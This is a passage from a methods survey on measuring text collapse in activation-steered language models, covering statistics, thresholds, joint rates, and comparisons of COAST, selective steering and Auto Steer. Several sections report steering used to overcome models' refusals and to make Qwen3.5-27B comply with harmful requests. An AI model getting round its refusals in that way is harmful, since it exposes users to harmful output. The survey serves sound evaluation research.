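When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma at c = −200, the basic test flagged 0 of 36 completions. The upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/39.84, or 9.6%, so the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. It takes 73 completions without a failure to bring that limit below 5%, and 381 to bring it below 1%. With 3 failures in 36, the measured rate is 8.3% and the interval runs from 2.9% to 21.8%.

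These figures assume that the completions are independent. The 36 Gemma completions came from only three prompts, with 12 samples each, and samples from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction replaces n with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of completions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between completions that share a prompt. If ρ were 0.3 here, the 36 completions would be worth about 8, and the upper limit would rise from 9.6% to 31%.

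Resampling by prompt avoids guessing ρ. With eight prompts, one draws eight at random with replacement, keeps all the completions of each drawn prompt, and computes the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for the share of completions that used philosophical words, which was 8 of 96 in one setting. The Wilson interval was 4.3% to 15.6%, while resampling by prompt gave a wider interval of 0% to 20.8%.

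The resampling method doesn't work when no completions failed. Every resample of the 36 Gemma completions has a failure rate of 0%, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%, which is far too narrow. The most cautious alternative is to count each prompt as a single observation, which gives zero failures in three and an upper limit of 56%. That high limit is a good reason to use more prompts rather than more samples of the same ones.

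### Choose the threshold beforehand

A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the rates can place it just above the rate for the setting with the best behavioural result. The two main thresholds in recent work avoid this because the researchers registered them in advance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set three conditions for saying that a feature changes the model's voice without breaking the text. One was that fewer than 10% of completions fail the basic test. The 10% limit seems to be a convention, and how strict it is depends on the test. The recycled answers from Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature at +500 easily met this condition.

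When more than 20% of a setting's answers are degenerate, Sharma and colleagues report its results but base no claims on them. If at least 80% are degenerate under all five ways of handling the notes, they call the strength a crash. They exclude degenerate answers when they compute sycophancy. They describe the 20% limit as a reporting rule and "not a demonstrated bias bound", because the remaining answers could be unrepresentative even below it.

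One can work out how much bias a limit allows. If a share d of the answers is degenerate and the target behaviour appears in a share r of the rest, the rate that all the answers would have shown without the breakage lies between

(1 − d)r and (1 − d)r + d

With r = 40%, the range is 32% to 52% when d is 20%, 36% to 46% when d is 10%, and 39% to 41% when d is 2%. The width of the range always equals d. A limit of 20% may be fine for an effect of 50 points, but it is far too loose for the 4.5-point drop in sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues discuss. Under 2% of answers were degenerate in that comparison, well below the limit. It therefore makes sense to set the limit well below the smallest effect one hopes to claim.

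A fair rule would call a setting collapsed if the whole Wilson interval for its share of degenerate answers is above the threshold, sound if the whole interval is below it, and undecided otherwise. At α = 6, with the notes left as they were, 19.0% of Llama's 1,550 answers were degenerate, just under the threshold. The interval runs from 17.1% to 21.0%, so the setting is undecided even with 1,550 answers. With a 10% threshold, it would clearly have collapsed.

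### Behaviour, direction and timing

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies when steering breaks text. Contrastive activation addition is the usual method of adding the difference between two average activations. The paper examines open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steered towards or away from seven behaviours relevant to alignment.

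The study divides failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and defines a numerical criterion for each. Truncation collapse presumably means that answers end too soon. The authorship-style paper uses "truncated" in nearly the opposite sense, for a text that fails to end, so anyone who uses the word needs to define it.

Collapse could set in abruptly, and some behaviours and directions were more vulnerable than others. According to the study, collapse depends on both the steering strength and how the behaviour and direction interact. This fits the differences between positive and negative steering in other experiments. It also means that finding a safe strength for one behaviour is not evidence that the same strength is safe for another.

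Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and still changed the behaviour. A likely reason is that the model continues in the manner of its opening, while its later tokens are no longer perturbed. But if the opening already contains a loop, the model could keep copying it after the steering stops. A long answer may also drift back to the model's normal behaviour, so it helps to score the end of the text separately from the beginning.

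### Steered summaries

Braun and colleagues made the widest comparison across model sizes, testing thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the models for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at strengths from −5 to 5, and had them summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. They measured repetition with distinct-2, fluency with perplexity, and faithfulness by comparing each summary with a reference.

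Quality fell substantially in all thirteen models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. The invented facts that precede the loops were much more common under sentiment steering than under readability steering. The decline in quality also depended on the property being steered. In Llama 8B, scores against the reference summaries were stable under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5, then fell steadily beyond that range. Under toxicity steering, quality dropped sharply above 1.

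These results are average quality scores, and the researchers set no limit on the share of broken summaries. In most of the experiments, the next strength tested after 2 was 5, so loops could have become common anywhere between the two. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5, because the text had become too damaged to stay on any topic.

Prompting did almost no harm to quality, but its effect was often weaker than that of steering. With Llama 1B on news articles, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 when the prompt asked for an optimistic summary. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also found that prompting produced more coherent text. In that study, steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating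 public figures.

Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining steering with prompting. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At a given strength, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so its advantage comes from needing less steering. They also tried switching the vector off at any token where the model's activity was already further towards the target than the average training example, which protected the text but weakened the effect.

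### Differences between models

Larger models degraded less in the summaries, and Braun and colleagues suggest that the extra layers absorb the perturbation. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found something similar in Llama 3. On multiple-choice questions, steering increased the target behaviour up to a strength of 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to 6 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Both models wrote gibberish at strengths beyond ±10. In free text, the smaller model lost coherence much faster as strength increased.

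Hao and colleagues noticed that the larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched sideways. A change of units would also produce this stretch, and neither study reported strength as a fraction of the stream's length. If the steering vector was about a third as long relative to the stream in the larger model, that alone could stretch the curve threefold.

But on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the smaller model held up better. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, it scored 3.7% above its unsteered level, while the larger model scored 8.4% below its own. Larger models may plausibly be sturdier, but the evidence doesn't show that size is the cause.

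Sharma and colleagues' four models further weaken the case for size. All four received vectors of the same length at the same layers, at ten strengths from −6 to 30.

| Model | At most 20% degenerate | More than 20% degenerate | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | – | −6, and 6 or above |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5, and 6 in two of five prompt conditions | −6, and 6 in the other three conditions | 20 or above |
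| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | – | – |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | – | – |

Mistral and Llama are similar in size and both have 32 layers, yet a strength of 6 destroyed the output of one and only damaged that of the other. Phi, the smallest of the four, was among the most robust. The lengths of the residual streams are again missing, so part of the difference could come from the units. The ranges also describe only the form of the text, not its accuracy. Qwen stayed under the limit at α = 30, but its average accuracy fell from 38% to 25% according to one of the three judge models.

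For Llama, α can be roughly converted to a fraction of the stream's length. Sharma and colleagues add the vector after three consecutive blocks, and the stream carries each addition forward, so α = 6 adds about 18 in total. That is about half the stream length of 35 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at nearly the same depth. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed features by that amount, 12.5% of control completions broke with one feature and 20.8% with three. Sharma and colleagues found that between 18% and 57% broke at α = ±6. These ranges overlap even though the directions, prompts and tests were all different, which is decent support for measuring strength relative to the stream.

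Models can also differ in how they fail. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered small models towards emotions and found that some with about a billion parameters fell into repetition, such as "contentment contentment". Others became incoherent and often switched to other languages. The paper sorted the models by the ratio by which perplexity rose with steering strength, and the repetitive models had low ratios because their text was so predictable. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped only the incoherent output.

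### Jump or slope

If collapse is sudden, a researcher can work safely just below the threshold, but if it is gradual, some completions already fail well below it. The table gives the share of completions that failed at increasing strengths. The studies used different tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and perturbation | Strengths | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features amplified | 500, 1000 | 0%, 100% |
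| Qwen3-1.7B, the same features suppressed | −500, −1000, −1500 | 4%, 31%, 51% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, "metaphysical questions" amplified | 500, 1000 | 4%, 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered towards sycophancy | 6, 20 | 19%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, steered on harmful requests | 1, 3, 5 | 0%, 80%, 99% |

The last row comes from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, where the number of answers above a coherence threshold fell from all 313 to 63 and then to 4. The paper explicitly declines to call this a phase transition. This is right because a steep but continuous decline and a sudden drop look the same when the steering strengths tested are so far apart.

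The basic test exaggerates how sudden the change is in the first row, the one that looks most like a jump. At +500 the test flagged nothing, but the vocabulary had already shrunk badly, so the text was deteriorating well before it met the test's definition of a loop. Suppressing the same three features produced a gradual rise on the same test.

Braun and colleagues likewise describe a gradual decline for most properties and a steep one for toxicity. The abrupt collapse in the ICML study is harder to compare, because a decline can look more abrupt when the tested strengths are further apart. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and type of vector, and between 18% and 57% of answers were degenerate at ±6, so the answers did not all break at the same strength.

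The degeneration rate can rise gradually with strength α even if each completion collapses abruptly. Suppose each prompt has its own breaking point, the strength at which its completion collapses. The degeneration rate at α is then the share of prompts whose breaking point is at or below α. If the breaking points are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate climbs from 10% to 90% as α increases by 1.3. With a standard deviation of 3, the same climb requires an increase of 7.7.

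Some evidence suggests that breaking points vary between inputs. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* reports that a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and push others into degeneration, so its method searches for the largest usable strength for each input. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) finds the same problem in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in several passes. In these models, a strength that moves the most resistant examples overshoots those that already lean towards the target, and these lose coherence first. The paper also proves, under a simplified model of steering, that sometimes no single strength can move every example to the target and keep them all coherent.

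For whole settings, the data favour a continuous rise in collapse as perturbation strength increases, though the rise is sometimes very steep. Single completions may still collapse suddenly, because repetition can reinforce itself, but none of these experiments tested individual prompts at small enough steps in strength to show whether they do. A good test would use about a hundred prompts, greedy decoding and perhaps twenty strengths between the last sound setting and the first collapsed one. Recording the strength at which each prompt's output first collapses, and whether it stays collapsed at higher strengths, would show how a typical failure develops and how much prompts differ.

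## Reporting the behaviour and the damage together

A perturbation can produce more of the target behaviour and more broken text at the same time. Whether it then looks like a success depends largely on which completions the researcher includes in the denominator. In an invented example, a researcher runs the same 200 prompts in two settings, with one completion per prompt.

| Completions | Setting A | Setting B |
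|---|---|---|
| Sound, with the behaviour | 78 | 55 |
| Sound, without it | 118 | 25 |
| Degenerate, with the behaviour | 2 | 95 |
| Degenerate, without it | 2 | 25 |

These counts give three different success rates.

| Rate | What it divides | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All completions with the behaviour, by all completions | 80/200 = 40% | 150/200 = 75% |
| Conditional | Sound completions with the behaviour, by sound completions | 78/196 = 40% | 55/80 = 69% |
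| Joint | Sound completions with the behaviour, by all completions | 78/200 = 39% | 55/200 = 27.5% |

B is well ahead on the raw and conditional rates, but A is ahead on the joint rate.

### What each rate is good for

The raw rate is how often the behaviour detector fires. It is a poor measure of usefulness, since 95 of the 150 hits in setting B are broken texts. It is still worth reporting, because a raw rate far above the joint rate suggests that the detector is counting broken text as success.

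The conditional rate matters to someone who can detect broken answers automatically and ask again. In setting B, they would need 2.5 attempts on average to get a sound answer if all prompts were equally likely to produce broken ones. In practice some prompts produce broken answers more often than others, and the 80 that gave sound answers in setting B might be ones that tend to elicit the behaviour even without the perturbation. Computing the rates for setting A and the unperturbed model on the same 80 prompts would help check this.

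The joint rate is how often a prompt produces a usable answer that shows the behaviour. It equals the conditional rate multiplied by the share of sound completions. For setting B, the joint rate is 0.6875 × 0.40 = 0.275. It is the most relevant of the three rates for most uses of steering.

When the aim is to *reduce* a behaviour, the right measure is the share of completions that are sound and don't show the behaviour. That share is 59% in setting A and 12.5% in setting B. The joint rate of 27.5% would make setting B look better than setting A, although B mostly just produced broken text.

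### A joint rate on Qwen3.5-27B

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a joint rate, the share of all 313 prompts for which the answer both went along with a harmful request and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

The joint rate rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The number of coherent answers fell from 313 at strength 1 to 63 at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. The joint rate was low at strength 1 because the model almost never showed the behaviour, and it was zero at strength 5 because the model gave almost no coherent answers. The paper rightly warns against taking the drop at high strength for a return to safe behaviour.

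The conditional rate would have given a very different impression. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers (63%) showed the behaviour, although four in five of all answers were broken. At strength 5, none of the 4 coherent answers showed it, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 49% because four answers are too few to estimate the rate well.

The same paper has a useful control. The researchers made their vector by fine-tuning the model on insecure program code and averaging the change in its activations, then made a second vector in the same way from secure code. At strength 3, in a different range of layers from the sweep above, the secure-code vector gave a joint rate of 0%. All 313 answers passed the coherence test, so the zero means the behaviour was absent. The control would be stronger if the paper reported the lengths of the two vectors.

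The paper also reports two different joint rates for what appear to be the same vector, strength and layers, 23.3% in the main comparison and 33.6% in the study of layers. With 313 prompts, sampling noise would not usually produce a gap of ten points, so some unstated detail of the runs probably differed.

### The case for a single number

A researcher who sweeps hundreds of settings needs a single number to rank them by. Choosing that number in advance also prevents the researcher from reporting whichever of behaviour or fluency looks better at each setting.

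The joint rate is one candidate. Another is the harmonic mean, which AxBench uses to combine its scores for concept, relevance and fluency:

H = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean, H, is 0 if any score is 0, which is a sensible penalty for broken text. For example, a text that is full of the target concept and relevant to the question but unreadable scores 2, 2 and 0. Its H is 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

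The harmonic mean should be computed for each completion and then averaged, though. Suppose there are two completions and only two scores, behaviour and fluency. One completion scores 2 for behaviour and 0 for fluency, and the other scores 0 and 2. Neither is useful, and each has a harmonic mean of 0. But averaging the scores first gives 1 for both behaviour and fluency, and the harmonic mean of those averages is also 1.

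### The case against it

Readers can't work out the separate rates of behaviour and damage from a joint rate alone. A joint rate of 30% could come from a setting that breaks no answers and shows the behaviour in 30% of them, or from one that breaks 60% of answers and shows the behaviour in three quarters of the rest. Most people would clearly prefer one of these settings to the other.

Every combined score also contains an exchange rate between behaviour and damage, usually an unstated one. The joint rate gives a broken answer the same value as a sound answer without the behaviour. For a researcher collecting training examples that may be fine, because both go in the bin. For a company answering customers, a page of "and and and" is much worse than a polite reply that isn't as cheerful as it should have been. One can make the exchange rate explicit:

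value = joint rate − w × degeneration rate

Here w is the harm of a broken answer relative to the benefit of a successful one, and setting w = 0 gives the joint rate.

A combined score is reasonable for searching but inadequate when published alone. Publishing the four counts takes one small table and lets readers compute whichever rate they need.

### Curves and budgets

A trade-off curve shows behaviour and damage as separate quantities, plotted against each other with a point for each perturbation strength. One method is clearly better than another if its curve shows less damage at every level of effect. If the curves cross, neither method is better in general. The methods can be compared only over the range of effect that both curves cover.

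Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, includes a plot of this kind. The model had to write one question about a topic, and the steering had to determine the question's type, such as causes or alternatives. A judge model picked the type that fitted best and scored fluency and form from 0 to 5. For most of the seven types, as steering strength increased, the share of questions of the intended type rose at first while fluency stayed high, and then fluency fell. For questions about causes and about evidence, fluency started to fall at smaller strengths.

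Morise then reduces each curve to its best effect within a damage limit, meaning the highest share of correct questions among settings whose average fluency score is above a threshold. This is a good compromise because the threshold makes the trade-off between effect and fluency visible. However, the threshold was 4.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Gemma-2-9B, so the two sets of results are based on different standards.

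*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also uses a budget, and accepts only settings that keep at least 90% of the coherence score of a well-behaved, unsteered model. Because this limit applies to an average, some answers can collapse without exceeding it. If the unsteered model scores 95 and steering reduces one answer in ten to 0 but leaves the others unchanged, the average is 85.5, exactly at the limit. Morise's limit of 4.5 would likewise allow one text in ten to score 0 if all the others scored 5. A budget on the degeneration rate avoids this problem, and the threshold for collapse can serve as an upper bound for that budget.

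Picking the best setting also biases the result. On Gemma, Morise tried 17 strengths with two versions of each vector, or 34 combinations, and reported the best one that stayed within the limit. Some of that combination's lead over the runners-up will be luck. A plain instruction in the prompt, if tried only once, doesn't get this advantage from selection. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring it on another removes the bias.

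### A two-step rule for choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a procedure that ends in a budget of this kind:

1. Find α*, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, and search only between 0 and α*. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Within that range, choose the strength at which the target concept appears most often, subject to a limit on lost quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

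The first step takes little compute, because one can give the model a few dozen unrelated prompts and compare its next-token probabilities without generating any text. This step also avoids wasting a sweep on perturbation strengths at which the model gives every prompt the same answer.

α* is probably too high a limit on strength, because phrase loops can be common well before the output stops depending on the prompt. A limit on cross-entropy over human text can also miss these loops. It would be better to maximise the joint rate while limiting the degeneration rate. If the goal is to suppress a behaviour, the search must also cover negative strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest the rule in their conclusion but do not test it.

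The hope that a good range exists predates their theory, and the term "sweet spot" goes back at least to Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet, which tried to reduce social biases by turning SAE features up or down. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, outside that range, the study found a loss of coherence at extreme strengths and unpredictable effects on behaviours that nobody had meant to change. It also notes that some features steered the model much more effectively than others, so a range that works for one feature is only a starting guess for another.

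### What a fair comparison needs

Many papers claim that a new method does less damage than plain vector addition. A weaker perturbation also does less damage, so a fair comparison must hold either the effect or the damage equal. One can adjust the strength of each method until the behaviour is equally common and then compare the degeneration rates, or match the degeneration rates and then compare how common the behaviour is. Using the same α does not ensure that either is equal, because α rarely has the same meaning in both methods.

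A comparison should also include a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Prompting is easy and usually leaves the text intact, as it did in the experiments on steered summaries, so a steering method that can't beat it needs another justification, such as that someone else controls the prompt. The researcher should put comparable effort into the prompt and the vector, because testing a one-sentence prompt against a sweep of a hundred steering settings favours steering.

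The third requirement is a set of random directions of the same length, added at the same positions. Random directions can also break text, so they show how much of the damage comes from the size of the perturbation alone. If the behaviour detector fires more often under a random direction than with no steering, it is probably reacting to broken text.

### COAST

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, present a method called COAST. It replaces the activation h with a new one, x, of the same length. The researcher fixes how closely x must line up with the steering direction, and among all the candidates that satisfy this, COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

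(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, and it determines how heavily a shift in each direction is penalised. If ordinary activations have a mean square of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, the same shift is penalised nine times as much along the first. If all directions were penalised equally, the solution would be to rotate h straight towards the steering direction, an existing method known as Slerp.

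The researchers tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often steering overcame the models' usual refusals and plotted this against accuracy on six short ability tests. On Gemma-2-9B, steering by plain addition lowered accuracy by 10 to 20% when it overcame refusals on 30 to 40% of requests. With COAST, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with plain addition at the same success rate. Comparing the methods at equal success rates is a strength of the paper, but the 20% figure comes from the most favourable point.

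Comparing COAST with plain addition doesn't show that COAST's matrix is what helps, because COAST also keeps the activation's length unchanged. Slerp keeps the length unchanged too but has no matrix, so comparing COAST with slerp isolates the matrix's effect.

| Model | Success rate, Slerp | Success rate, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
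| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The results are close to a tie. The largest difference is two points of success on the smallest model, and the results table gives no confidence intervals. The figures are averaged over steering angles from 0° to 180°, including angles too weak or too strong to be useful, which could hide a real advantage in the useful range. Most of the improvement over plain addition may come from keeping the activation vector's length fixed.

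Nguyen and colleagues also found that the quantity COAST minimises has a correlation with accuracy stronger than −0.9 on all six tests of Qwen2.5-14B. However, the points come from different strengths, and at higher strengths the perturbation gets larger and accuracy falls, so almost any measure of size would correlate with accuracy. Comparing perturbations of the same size but with different values of COAST's quantity would be more convincing.

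The baselines were plain addition, Slerp, a method that rotates activations within a fixed plane, and no steering. They did not include random directions or prompting. The ability tests also do not measure how often outputs loop, so COAST might do better or worse on repetition than these figures suggest.

### Selective steering

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tries to limit damage by leaving most tokens alone. Besides the fixed-target method described earlier, which acts only where the stream's projection onto the steering direction u is below a boundary m, it tests a mirror method that reflects the projection across that boundary:

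h′ = h + 2α(m − h·u)u, if h·u < m

With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to +3, while a token at −0.1 moves only to +0.1. Tokens already above the boundary do not move.

The researchers instructed each model in a system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table gives the trait score followed by the coherence score, at the best setting within the 90% budget.

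| Model and trait | No steering | Plain addition | Fixed target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

The Qwen rows are close to a comparison at equal damage, because coherence hardly differs between methods. The selective methods are better by six or seven points for compassion, but plain addition is better by 14 and 26 points for honesty. Neither approach is better overall when coherence is the only measure of damage.

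The claim of less damage rests mainly on other tests. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, unsteered Llama scored 82.2. Honesty steering lowered the score by about 3 points with the mirror method, 13 with plain addition and 16 with the fixed-target method. But the mirror method also raised honesty by only 38 points, compared with 51 for plain addition, and weaker plain addition might have lowered the MMLU score less too. Under compassion steering, the losses were roughly 0 for the mirror method, 4 for the fixed target and 7 for plain addition, which is also the order of their effects from weakest to strongest. These results could all lie on one trade-off curve between steering effect and MMLU score.

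The fixed-target method did badly on honesty because, on Llama, ordinary exam questions fall near or below the honesty boundary. The method was designed to leave harmless text alone, but it steered these questions anyway. Anyone using a boundary of this kind should first check where unrelated prompts fall.

The evidence on repetition is more favourable. In ten-turn conversations with an upset user, the share of repeated 4-grams within Llama's replies rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn under plain addition. It rose less under the fixed target and stayed flat under the mirror method. The compassion scores were again unequal, at 78, 75 and 71, but a seven-point gap seems too small to explain such a large difference in repetition. At higher strengths, plain addition also lengthened Llama's compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024,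 which is a likely sign of loops. In the honesty conversations, repetition within a reply stayed below 5% under all three methods.

With a benign system prompt, the study's model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, better than any steering result. This is a rough prompting baseline, but it isn't a realistic alternative when an attacker controls the system prompt. A fairer comparison would keep the hostile prompt and add an instruction to ignore it.

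### Auto Steer against a prompt

Sprejer and colleagues compared steering with a prompt. Goodfire's Auto Steer tool takes a plain description such as "be funny", finds SAE features that distinguish funny texts from others, and sets their values. The researchers tried 14 descriptions on 171 MMLU questions and asked the model to explain its reasoning before it answered. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5. The last column, added here for comparison, is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

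| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 2.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% | 3.82 |
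| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% | 3.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% | 3.80 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it also severely degraded the output. On the smaller model, it halved coherence and lowered accuracy by 20 points. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that were marked wrong because they lacked the required answer tag, but the researchers found that these answers were mostly incoherent too.

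Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting has the best overall balance. This is less impressive for the 70B model, where the prompt preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. The methods being compared differed in both effect and damage, and Auto Steer has only one result per model rather than results across a range of strengths. A gentler version of Auto Steer might have matched the prompt's small effect with little damage, and a more insistent prompt might have matched Auto Steer's effect.

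The averages over 14 behaviours also hide differences between them. The models already answer exam questions in a formal, analytical way, so they scored 4.9 for "professional" without steering and had nothing to gain from it. Humour was almost absent without steering. Auto Steer could produce it, but the 8B model's accuracy then fell to 32% and its coherence to 1.4. With "educational", accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

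The last column illustrates the problem with reporting a single number. For the 70B model, the four conditions score between 3.73 and 3.82, although their accuracies range from 73% to 87%. For the 8B model, the unperturbed condition scores higher than both conditions that use Auto Steer. A harmonic mean of averages can favour leaving the model unperturbed when its behaviour score is already middling.

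The researchers report that behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5, while coherence on the 8B model ranged from 1 to 5. Average scores can't show whether the funny answers were also the coherent ones, so a joint rate would have been more informative.

### A sample results table

The table below continues the invented example from the start, where setting A is α = 2 and setting B is α = 4. Each setting has one greedy completion for each of the same 200 prompts. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals. The random directions have the same length as the steering vector at the strength shown.

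| Setting | Degenerate | Behaviour in any completion | Sound with behaviour | Joint rate | Behaviour among sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2: 1% (0.3–3.6) | 12 | 12 | 6% (3.5–10.2) | 6% |
| Prompt only | 2: 1% (0.3–3.6) | 70 | 70 | 35% (28.7–41.8) | 35% |
| α = −2 | 5: 2.5% (1.1–5.7) | 3 | 3 | 1.5% (0.5–4.3) | 2% |
| α = 1 | 3: 1.5% (0.5–4.3) | 34 | 33 | 16.5% (12.0–22.3) | 17% |
| α = 2 | 4: 2% (0.8–5.0) | 80 | 78 | 39% (32.5–45.9) | 40% |
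| α = 3 | 42: 21% (15.9–27.2) | 118 | 91 | 45.5% (38.7–52.4) | 58% |
| α = 4 | 120: 60% (53.1–66.5) | 150 | 55 | 27.5% (21.8–34.1) | 69% |
| Random, as α = 2 | 6: 3% (1.4–6.4) | 13 | 12 | 6% (3.5–10.2) | 6% |
| Random, as α = 4 | 70: 35% (28.7–41.8) | 24 | 8 | 4% (2.0–7.7) | 6% |

The raw rate peaks at α = 4 and the joint rate at α = 3. A researcher who allows at most 10% degenerate completions would choose α = 2. Moving from α = 2 to α = 3 raises the joint rate by 6.5 points and the rate of degenerate completions by 19 points, so it is worthwhile only if w, the penalty for a degenerate completion, is less than about a third of the value of a success (6.5/19 = 0.34).

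The large random direction doubles the raw rate from 6% to 12%, but 16 of its 24 hits are degenerate. The detector is therefore flagging broken text, so the raw rate at α = 4 is not very reliable.

It is also unclear whether steering at α = 2 beats prompting. The joint rates are 39% and 35%. Because both methods were tested on the same 200 prompts, the best test uses only the prompts where one method succeeded and the other failed. Suppose only steering succeeded on 30 prompts and only prompting succeeded on 22. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of about 7 in either direction would be typical (√52 = 7.2), so a gap of 8 is weak evidence that steering is better.

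### Checklist

A reader should be able to find each of these in the paper or its appendix:

- The unperturbed model, a prompt that asks for the behaviour, and several random directions of matched length, all on the same prompts as the perturbed model.
- The full sweep over both signs, including the settings that collapsed, with each strength also given as a fraction of the residual stream's length.
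- The four counts for every setting, so that readers can compute the raw, conditional and joint rates themselves. Empty answers and answers that the judge failed to score count as degenerate.
- Intervals for the degeneration rate and the joint rate, with resampling by prompt where there are several completions per prompt.
- The decoding method, temperature, repetition penalty, length limit and random seed, and exactly which layers and token positions the perturbation covers.
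- The rules of the degeneration test and the full instructions to any judge, with the number of unperturbed completions they flag and a check against human labels.
- The damage budget and the rule for choosing a setting, both fixed before the sweep, and results for the chosen setting on prompts that played no part in the choice.
- Unselected samples from every setting, such as the completions for the first ten prompts, printed whole. Ten complete texts are often enough to reveal a loop that every score has missed.
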